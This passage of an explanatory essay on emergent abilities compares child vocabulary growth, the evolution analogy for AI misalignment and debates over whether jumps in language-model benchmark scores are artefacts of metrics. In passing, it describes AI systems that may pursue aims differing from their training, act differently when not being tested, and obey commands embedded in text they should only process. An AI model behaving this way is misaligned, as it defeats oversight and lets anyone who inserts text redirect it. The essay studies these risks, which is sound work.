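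Neural networks and brains also learn from mistakes in different ways. During a language model's initial training, backpropagation provides an exact correction for every token the model predicts. A child may also guess the next word, but much of the useful correction comes from what happens afterwards, such as getting juice after asking for milk. Neuroscientists have not established that the brain performs any calculation equivalent to backpropagation. Brains also grow and remove connections as they learn, whereas training a standard network changes only the strengths of its connections.

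### The vocabulary explosion

Children start to learn words much faster in their second year. Textbooks long described a sudden "vocabulary explosion" once a child knew about 50 words, and psychologists proposed sudden mental changes to explain it, such as the insight that everything has a name. The explosion looks like a human example of an emergent ability, so it matters whether it really happens.

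Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, noticed that earlier researchers had mostly checked whether children reached a threshold, such as ten new words within two and a half weeks. Every normal child must reach it eventually, because people know around 60,000 words by the age of 18. Reaching it shows that the child has become faster, but not that the change was sudden. A child could reach it just by learning the names of animals on a visit to the zoo.

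They proposed a stricter test. For each child, they plotted the number of new words a day against the number the child already knew. A spurt should give an S-shaped curve, in which a slow rate rises quickly to a faster one and stays there. Gradual improvement should fit a simpler quadratic curve, without the quick transition. They counted a spurt only if the data were at least 100 times as probable under the S-shaped curve as under the quadratic. Of 38 children whose parents had kept diaries of their words, 5 had a spurt, or 7 counting borderline cases. The 38 included 17 children from an earlier study whose researchers had found spurts in 13 of 18. By the stricter test, only 1 or 2 of the 17 had one.

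McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, showed that a child's vocabulary growth can speed up even if the child never gets better at learning. He simulated a child learning 10,000 words at once. Each word gained one point at every time step, and the child knew the word once its points reached a threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve centred on 4,000 points, so a few words were easy and many more were of middling difficulty. Vocabulary growth therefore sped up as the child reached the words of middling difficulty.

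For example, suppose the number of steps needed to learn each of the 10,000 words follows a bell curve, with about two thirds of the words needing between 3,000 and 5,000 steps. Only about 230 words would need fewer than 2,000 steps, while nearly 4,800 would need between 2,000 and 4,000. The child would learn about twenty times as many words in the second 2,000 steps as in the first, with no change in effort or skill. In McMurray's simulations, learning accelerated even when each new word made the remaining ones harder. He argued that learning should accelerate in any system that learns many things in parallel, provided that few of them are easy and more are hard.

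GPT-2 seems to learn grammar in parallel, since Evanson and colleagues found that 95% of their tests began to improve within the first 300 training steps, including those the models mastered last. If an ability depends on many small skills, a count of finished skills could therefore shoot up while each skill improves steadily. (A similar dispute, over whether scoring creates the jumps in language models' abilities, comes later.)

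The evidence from children has since become more complicated. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) followed 45 children learning English, French or both, and reported that 76% had a vocabulary spurt on at least one measure. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to vocabulary size, whereas Ganger and Brent had tested for a sudden change in the rate of learning. Vocabulary also follows an S-shaped curve in McMurray's simulation, so this kind of spurt doesn't require a mental breakthrough. The children's spurts came earlier in languages they heard more, and the study concluded that steady accumulation explained the results better than sudden mental change.

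However, children do seem to get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He gave each child an ability θ, which grows with age t:

θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

In this formula, ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age and H is a constant for waking hours. The odds that a child says a particular word depend on the difference between θ and the word's difficulty. If κ is 1, an hour of listening is worth the same at any age, as in McMurray's simulation. If κ is larger, later hours count for more. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Doubling a child's age doubles the odds of saying a word if κ is 1, and multiplies them by about 1,500 if κ is 10.6.

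Plain accumulation could not fit the ages at which children learned different words, and predicted that they wouldn't learn many early words until adolescence. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may learn "ibex" in one trip to the zoo. When Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent figure stayed around 1. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because the language they know helps them learn more. His evidence, a statistical fit to parents' reports, doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't restore the case for a sudden spurt, since children can improve greatly without an abrupt transition.

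A steep rise in the total number of words a child knows could come from a new way of thinking, from parallel learning or from a learner who steadily improves. The total alone can't show which explanation is right, and each would lead to a different forecast. The comparison with children is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test in networks. It gives developers a reason to watch for jumps, false beliefs midway through training and early damage that later training can't repair. It can't be used to estimate how often these will happen in a large language model, because the similarities hold for only some networks and tasks.

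### Evolution and contraception

The evolutionary comparison appears most prominently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that if people build AI more capable than humans, we will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For" draws on evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* retells the argument as saying that evolution optimised us purely for reproduction, yet we don't mind wearing condoms, so we shouldn't expect training a language model to go any better.

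The argument compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors could not reason about genes, so they could not pursue that goal directly. They had hunger, sexual desire and curiosity, which in their surroundings usually led to surviving children. Later, people became clever enough to change their surroundings. They invented contraception, which let them satisfy desire without having children, and applied their curiosity to mathematics that no ancestor had needed. Similarly, training favours parameters that produce high scores. The resulting system may pursue things that merely accompanied high scores during training, and this may become apparent only when the system becomes more capable or meets a new situation.

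Advanced mathematics was an unforeseen capability, while using contraception reflects a disposition that conflicts with what natural selection favoured. Unlike the comparison with childhood, the comparison with evolution therefore includes a case in which new abilities helped bring about behaviour at odds with the process that produced those abilities.

Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two claims that people tend to confuse. The modest claim, which is hard to deny, is that humans regularly give up some reproduction for other things they value. The controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about reproduction. Contraception supports the modest claim but gives much weaker support to the controversial one, since most people still want children and there are now more than eight billion of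 us.

Some critics object to describing fitness as a goal. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and evolution has no target in the sense that a training program has a loss to reduce. One commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepted most of this biology and agreed that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for a system acquiring the wrong aims. That seems right to that extent, because a process without a goal can select for certain results and still produce creatures that want something else.

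### Pope's objection

Before the book appeared, Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had criticised a related argument about speed. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Supporters of the idea point out that after a very long period of slow evolution, human brains began to learn far faster than evolution could change them, and civilisation followed quickly by evolutionary standards. They expect training to create a similar process inside a network, one that gains abilities much faster than training can add them.

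Pope replied that the human leap had a cause that is absent from training. Animals learn throughout their lives, and a whole generation performs many billions of learning steps. When the animals die, that learning is lost, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans avoided this loss by teaching one another, so each generation could start from what the last had learned. In training, each adjustment to a network's parameters is kept as the starting point for the next, so there is no large body of lost learning that a sudden change could begin to preserve.

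He did not rule out rapid progress. He thought AI systems might contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data, for instance by running a very fast cycle of biological experiments. But he expected these routes to produce a less abrupt rise than the one in the evolutionary story.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that Pope set too strict a standard. Explaining one event in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about everything else, and if it did, we would have to reject nearly every historical comparison. The *Response* also argued that Pope's own exceptions weaken his case. An AI that helps improve AI is rather like a human who works out how to teach other humans, and an AI that gathers its own data is like a culture that creates lessons for its children. If culture caused the leap in human abilities, AI might get its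 own version of culture.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* called part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, especially the idea that what each generation learns is lost when that generation dies. That idea is too simple, since many young songbirds learn their songs from older birds. If other animals pass on some of what they learn but never built a civilisation, then teaching alone can't explain why humans did.

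Pope's point about discarded learning still seems a good reason not to expect the same cause to produce a similar leap in AI, though his critics are right that an AI could speed up by another route. Neither point answers the argument from contraception. That argument applies even without a leap, as long as what a process rewards differs from what the resulting system wants and a change in circumstances exposes the difference.

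The likely size of the gap depends partly on who does the selecting. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Nobody supervised human evolution, whereas a dog breeder has a purpose, examines each litter and can change course. Developers likewise test their models during training and alter the data or the scoring when they dislike the results. Breeding has produced many friendly dogs, but also flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because selecting for the face also changed the airway. Breeders can also correct only the faults they observe, which is a serious limitation for developers if an AI behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

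Choosing a different analogy in this way changes the forecast considerably, although the facts about AI stay the same. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist says he keeps returning to human evolution because it is our only example of an outer process of optimisation producing a general intelligence inside the thing it optimised. That is a fair reason to take the example seriously, but a single example gives little information about probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of another success, after k successes in n trials, as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives two thirds after one success in one trial. However, this rule assumes a chance of one half before any evidence comes in. Someone who began with a belief worth one success in ten trials would move only to two in eleven, or 18%. Both estimates also treat evolution and training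 as trials of the same kind, which is what the two sides disagree about. Researchers can get a better sample by training many networks and counting how often an ability appears that the smaller ones showed no sign of.

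## Which abilities have appeared suddenly in larger language models?

AI companies often train the same design of language model in several sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same tests. Scores on most tests rose fairly smoothly with size. Arithmetic was an exception, and it has been the standard example of an emergent ability ever since.

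### Addition in GPT-3

The researchers used a method called few-shot prompting. The prompt gives the model several solved examples and then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its parameters stay the same, so this is not further training. For addition, the prompt contained 50 solved sums written as questions ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and only an exactly correct answer counted. In another test, the model saw 100 examples and then had to unscramble a word whose first two and last two letters were still in place. These are the percentages it got right:

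| Parameters | Two-digit sums | Three-digit sums | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 12.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 18.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 39.7 |

The results from the six smallest models gave little reason to expect the largest model's score on three-digit sums. Memorised answers don't explain that score. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 test sums and found only 17, and the model often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, as a person might. The largest model's accuracy on three-digit sums rose with the number of examples in the prompt, from 34% with none to about 65% with one and 80% with 50.

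However, OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step covers a thirteenfold increase in size. The ability may have improved steadily over that range, but these figures can't show whether it did.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used the same sums to illustrate how a model's loss can be predictable while its abilities are surprising. The paper compared this to the weather, which is easier to predict as a seasonal average than for a single day.

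They gave two more examples. The first was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Guessing scores 25%. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family scored below 30% at sizes under 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. The second was writing computer programs, tested on a family of Google models. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size to 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase. This is a weaker case, since the larger model still failed about seven times in eight.

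Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, were worried because companies keep building larger models without knowing which abilities will come with them. Companies can predict a larger model's loss, which gives them confidence that the model will probably be worth its cost. Some of its new abilities could be harmful, and tests on smaller models might not reveal them.

### Cases from five families of models

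Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases from GPT-3, Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. They usually measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters) and LaMDA at about 10^23 (68 billion). Scores above chance can still be low, and GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters still got more than nine in ten three-digit sums wrong.

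"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also lists converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, answering questions in Persian, and working out directions on a grid described in text. On the MMLU benchmark, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. That range is wide partly because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as much text, so the two models used about the same amount of computation.

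The most instructive case is probably the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and another about loans. Guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and none of the phrasings that Brown and colleagues tried helped much. BERT-Large, a far smaller model fine-tuned for the task, scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have done poorly because it reads text in only one direction, while the task requires looking back and forth between two sentences. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions.

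PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design, but only at 540 billion parameters and with about eight times GPT-3's training computation. The experts who knew GPT-3 best had a plausible theory of why it failed, but the change they proposed turned out to be unnecessary. A large model's failure is therefore poor evidence that its successor will fail too, even when someone can explain the failure.

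### How BIG-bench measured a breakthrough

A few striking cases do not show how common sudden jumps are. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, offered a broader sample. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by a BIG-bench author, the collection was meant to contain problems that models of the time could not solve.

The project gave each task two scores, whose formulas appear in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025):

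linearity = R / (root mean square of the steps)

breakthroughness = R / (root median square of the steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. R is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared step. The other version uses the median, or middle value, instead of the average. A single huge step raises the average sharply but barely affects the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high.

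If eight models improve by equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness are both 7. For GPT-3's results above, the scrambled words have a linearity of 5.7 and a breakthroughness of 13, while three-digit sums have a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of 321. The last figure is so large because the formula divides by the median step, which was only a quarter of a percentage point, or 5 questions in 2,000. Scores vary by about that much by luck. A large breakthroughness mainly indicates that scores barely changed between most of the models, so small chance differences can change it a lot.

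Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-bench's tasks by eye instead. They listed 67 tasks on which scores jumped, 58 on which scores rose smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. They left out 40 others for reasons such as overly noisy results. Jumps were about as common as smooth improvement, but the labels depend heavily on judgement. Wei and colleagues listed a task about the periodic table as smooth, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that the BIG-bench paper had singled it out for its high breakthroughness. Whether an ability appears suddenly also depends on the details of the test. Wei and colleagues counted BIG-bench's word unscrambling task as emergent, yet GPT-3's score rose with every increase in model size on the version in the table above.

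Nobody found a reliable way to predict which tasks would jump. The thesis reports that tasks relying on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or strict scoring. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend by subject, and were surprised that mathematics had relatively few jumps. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a clearer pattern when models are compared by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, instead of by size. On six breakthrough tasks, scores rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, while on 12 other tasks they rose gradually. A perplexity of 8, equivalent to a loss of about 2.1, means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

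Wei and colleagues called the tasks that no model could do prime candidates for future emergence. These included chess puzzles with a checkmate in one move and a Python programming challenge. They were soon proved right about programming, at least. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 93.7% on a different coding test.

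### Methods that help only large models

Some ways of using a model also seemed to work only above a certain size. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This did not help LaMDA with mathematical word problems until the model had 68 billion parameters. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that it helped the largest PaLM a great deal, and that the model solved 57% of GSM8K, a set of such problems. Nobody had explicitly trained these models to reason in steps.

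The model size at which a method starts to help varies widely. Fine-tuning a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition helped in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and improved them only at 68 billion. This apparent minimum size for following instructions was a limit of one training method. Other researchers soon got similar results from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, and OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

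### When larger models do worse

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 entries and gave prizes of $5,000 to 11. They awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many entries did not show convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

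Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. One asks for a quote ending in "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder" because they had learned the proverb better. Another tells the model to treat π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In a third, the prompt labels example bets as wise or foolish, and all the wise bets happen to win while all the foolish ones lose. It then asks whether a foolish bet that won was wise. Small models guessed, while larger ones followed the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its result.

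Many of these declines soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. Its largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. With increasing model size, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one and still got worse on four. On those four, adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline or reversed it at the largest size.

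They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that such tasks contain an easier task that gets in the way. Consider the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't handle the format and guesses, so it is right half the time. A medium-sized model knows that beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not", so it does worse than chance. A large enough model should notice the "not" and get the answer right. Accuracy would therefore fall before rising as models grew, even though they learned something useful at each stage.

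McKenzie and colleagues point out that "U-shaped" can sound too reassuring. On four of the six tasks, including the proverbs task, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. OpenAI's later GPT-4 answered every betting question correctly, after scores had fallen across four earlier models, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the proverbs.

On one task, performance improved with scale and then declined. The model had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them. Small models could not do this, and somewhat larger ones learned to copy the pattern. Beyond about 10^21 operations, models increasingly obeyed the commands instead, because they had become better at following instructions, an ability developers wanted. This is a security problem because anyone who can put text in front of such a model may be able to redirect it. Extrapolating from the smaller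 models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property". They also warned that scoring without partial credit could make gradual progress look sudden, an objection that others later developed. Their best evidence that the scale can vary came from 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM had also used less computation than either. It may have benefited from more text in other languages, more computer code or a different way of splitting numbers into tokens, but testing each difference separately would have taken too much computation.

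Small models have since improved a great deal. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on simple addition, and they scored between 98.5% and 100% without extra training in arithmetic. The version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters got 12% of two-digit sums right. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a model with 600 million parameters that scores 21 percentage points higher on GSM8K than a rival with a billion, so it must solve at least a fifth of the problems. Its developers also use MMLU to compare models of this size, although in 2022 models more than ten times as large scored no better than chance on it.

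The computation needed for training has not necessarily fallen as much as the number of parameters. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, whereas many current models learn from trillions. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 × 10^22 operations for each trillion tokens. That is twice what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed, and ten trillion tokens would take more than the largest GPT-3 did. Much of the fall in the number of parameters may therefore come from training small models for longer. Thresholds in computation may go out of date more slowly than thresholds in parameters, but they also vary between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to rise above chance at arithmetic.

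## Are the jumps produced by the way abilities are scored?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) extends Wei and colleagues' warning about scoring without partial credit into a general explanation of the jumps. It argues that models' answers may improve smoothly and predictably with size, and that the improvement looks sudden because of the metric researchers choose to score the answers.

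### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p that it gives to the right token then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, then:

P(whole answer right) = p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two compare as follows:

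| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The errors fall gradually, while the all-or-nothing score starts near zero and then rises sharply. The effect is stronger for longer answers. If an answer has 20 tokens, a model that gets 70% of tokens right produces a perfect answer less than once in a thousand attempts, and one that gets 95% right does so about 36% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent (a model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once), but they found that assuming independence was accurate enough to reproduce the shape of the published graphs.

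Small tests also make abilities seem to appear more suddenly. A model that answers correctly 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, since 0.995^100 is 0.61. A graph can therefore show several small models scoring zero, followed by a larger model that succeeds, even though accuracy was rising across the small models. Having few large models to test makes the jump look sharper because it leaves a gap where the curve is steepest.

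A multiple-choice answer may be a single token, so the formula for long answers can't explain a jump there. But the usual metric awards a point only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 10% to 49% leaves the score at zero, and raising it to 51% gives full marks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Suppose the heights of her jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. As the average rises from 90 to 110 centimetres, her success rate rises from 2% to 98%. For a whole benchmark score to jump like this, models would have to start getting many of the questions right at about the same size. If the questions varied widely in difficulty, the total would rise gradually.

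### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3. They asked the four versions then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement looked gradual. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

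However, four models are very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, with the 13-billion-parameter version missing. A rough check is to run the formula backwards on GPT-3's original scores for three-digit sums, treating each answer as three equally hard digits. The implied accuracy per digit is 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This is a much less dramatic rise than from 0.15% to 80%, but accuracy per digit still doubled when the model doubled in size, after less than doubling over the previous fiftyfold increase. These figures are approximate, because many of the sums have four digits and the errors are not independent, but they suggest that exact scoring exaggerated a bend that was already in the curve.

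For other families of models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a genuine jump should appear under any reasonable metric. Of the 39 metrics they examined, at most 5 showed possible jumps by the breakthroughness formula. Exact matching and the multiple-choice rule described above accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand.

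The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how many BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics in the first place. The count of 5 in 39 also depends on a strict cutoff. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the researchers counted a jump only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a breakthroughness of 8.5, so this rule would miss what most people would call a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly point out that a few jumps will probably occur by chance, since BIG-bench's 200-plus tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations.

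Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct test because their outputs were available. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody they knew of had reported any. In one family of networks, trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a well-chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Another family seemed to suddenly gain the ability to recognise handwritten characters when it had to get several right in a row. These experiments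 prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that metrics produced all the jumps in language models. The researchers claim only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that smoother metrics leave in place

Wei and colleagues had already argued that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. The hurdle argument is a partial reply to this. Wei and colleagues had also rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of these metrics are sharp too. BLEU, a translation metric, compares runs of up to four words, and can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it contains no run of four.

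A bend in the loss is harder to dismiss, because the loss is supposed to fall smoothly. Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's loss on six tasks where its scores had jumped. In the smaller models, the loss improved while the scores were still close to chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On the three tasks that required a written answer, however, the loss also bent at about the model size where the scores jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together until, at a certain size, they separated and accuracy rose. Below that size, the improvement in loss apparently didn't come from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

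Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a similar pattern when they compared models by overall loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (the MMLU exam, a Chinese equivalent, and the GSM8K mathematical problems in both languages), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

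For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option. This metric is continuous, yet it also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses any information about the questions, so a model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues also re-examined the LaMDA graphs that Schaeffer and colleagues had published and concluded that only the largest model had done better than uninformed guessing, although they had to guess how the scores had been scaled.

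This is a strong reply, but the thresholds Du and colleagues found mark where flat scores begin to rise, which is less startling than a jump from failing at a task to mastering it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

Better measurement of small models gives mixed results as well. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the same question to a model up to 100,000 times, stopping after one or two correct answers. If the second correct answer came on attempt 40,000, they estimated the success rate at 2 in 40,000, or 0.005%. On three tasks, models that an ordinary test would have scored at or near zero were improving steadily, much as the p^L formula predicts. Wei and colleagues had listed one of these tasks, naming a film from a string of emojis, as emergent.

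On five of eight other tasks, which involved following unusual patterns in the prompt, success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues proved that this can't be explained by tasks requiring several correct steps. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one increasingly limits the model's success, so growth should slow relative to the formula. Their evidence is limited, with 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, but it counts against the idea that every jump is many small improvements multiplied together.

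*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks. On every benchmark, performance changed gradually with size. But pooling so many models could hide jumps. If one family gains an ability at 13 billion parameters and another at 68 billion, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did with arithmetic, the average across families will rise more smoothly than either.

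More recent evidence still points to a mixture of causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples during a single training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that large differences between training runs remain when performance is measured with a continuous metric.

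### Is exact scoring the right measure?

Even if a smoother metric removes a jump, it may not measure what people want from a model. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38 and nothing else. Wei accepts that 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thinks partial credit would do little to measure whether the model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

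Token edit distance illustrates his point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* observes that if the right answer is 9724, a model that writes 2724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. Writing 9999 instead of 10000 is an error of only 1, but correcting it takes five edits if each digit is a token. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, criticises exact matching for treating an error of one like an error of a billion. The criticism is fair, but edit distance doesn't reliably distinguish small numerical errors from large ones either.

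Windows on Theory gives a more important defence of exact scoring. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. The formula that makes a jump look like an artefact then gives the model's chance of completing the whole task, which matters to the user. If a task has 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, a model that gets 95% of steps right will complete it 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A slight improvement at each step has taken it from useless to fairly dependable. The same would be true of a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network. If a model can recover from its mistakes, its success rate would rise more gradually.

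Exact scoring is usually the better guide to what people can do with a model today, while partial credit is better for noticing progress towards things it can't do yet. A developer worried about a dangerous ability needs both kinds of scoring.

### Many abilities or one?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises a separate proposal by Lu and colleagues (2023), who accepted that scores jump but questioned how many different abilities are involved. They suggested that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the examples in a few-shot prompt. They removed the examples and tested four families of models, including GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, on 22 tasks. The models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of sentences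 with nonsense words, which depends on knowing the forms of a language. Wei and colleagues had listed only the Hinduism task as a jump.

If Lu and colleagues are right, the long lists of emergent abilities overstate how many separate abilities appear unexpectedly, since one improvement in in-context learning could raise dozens of scores together. This would be somewhat reassuring, because researchers could monitor one underlying ability instead of hundreds. But larger models are better at in-context learning, so the proposal leaves open whether that ability itself appears suddenly. A general ability to take up new tasks also makes it harder to list in advance everything a model can do.

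Lu and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuning on instructions improves performance without producing genuine reasoning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions whether their findings still hold for later models, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Lu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what models needed in 2023 than of a permanent limit.

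### Smooth progress can still surprise people

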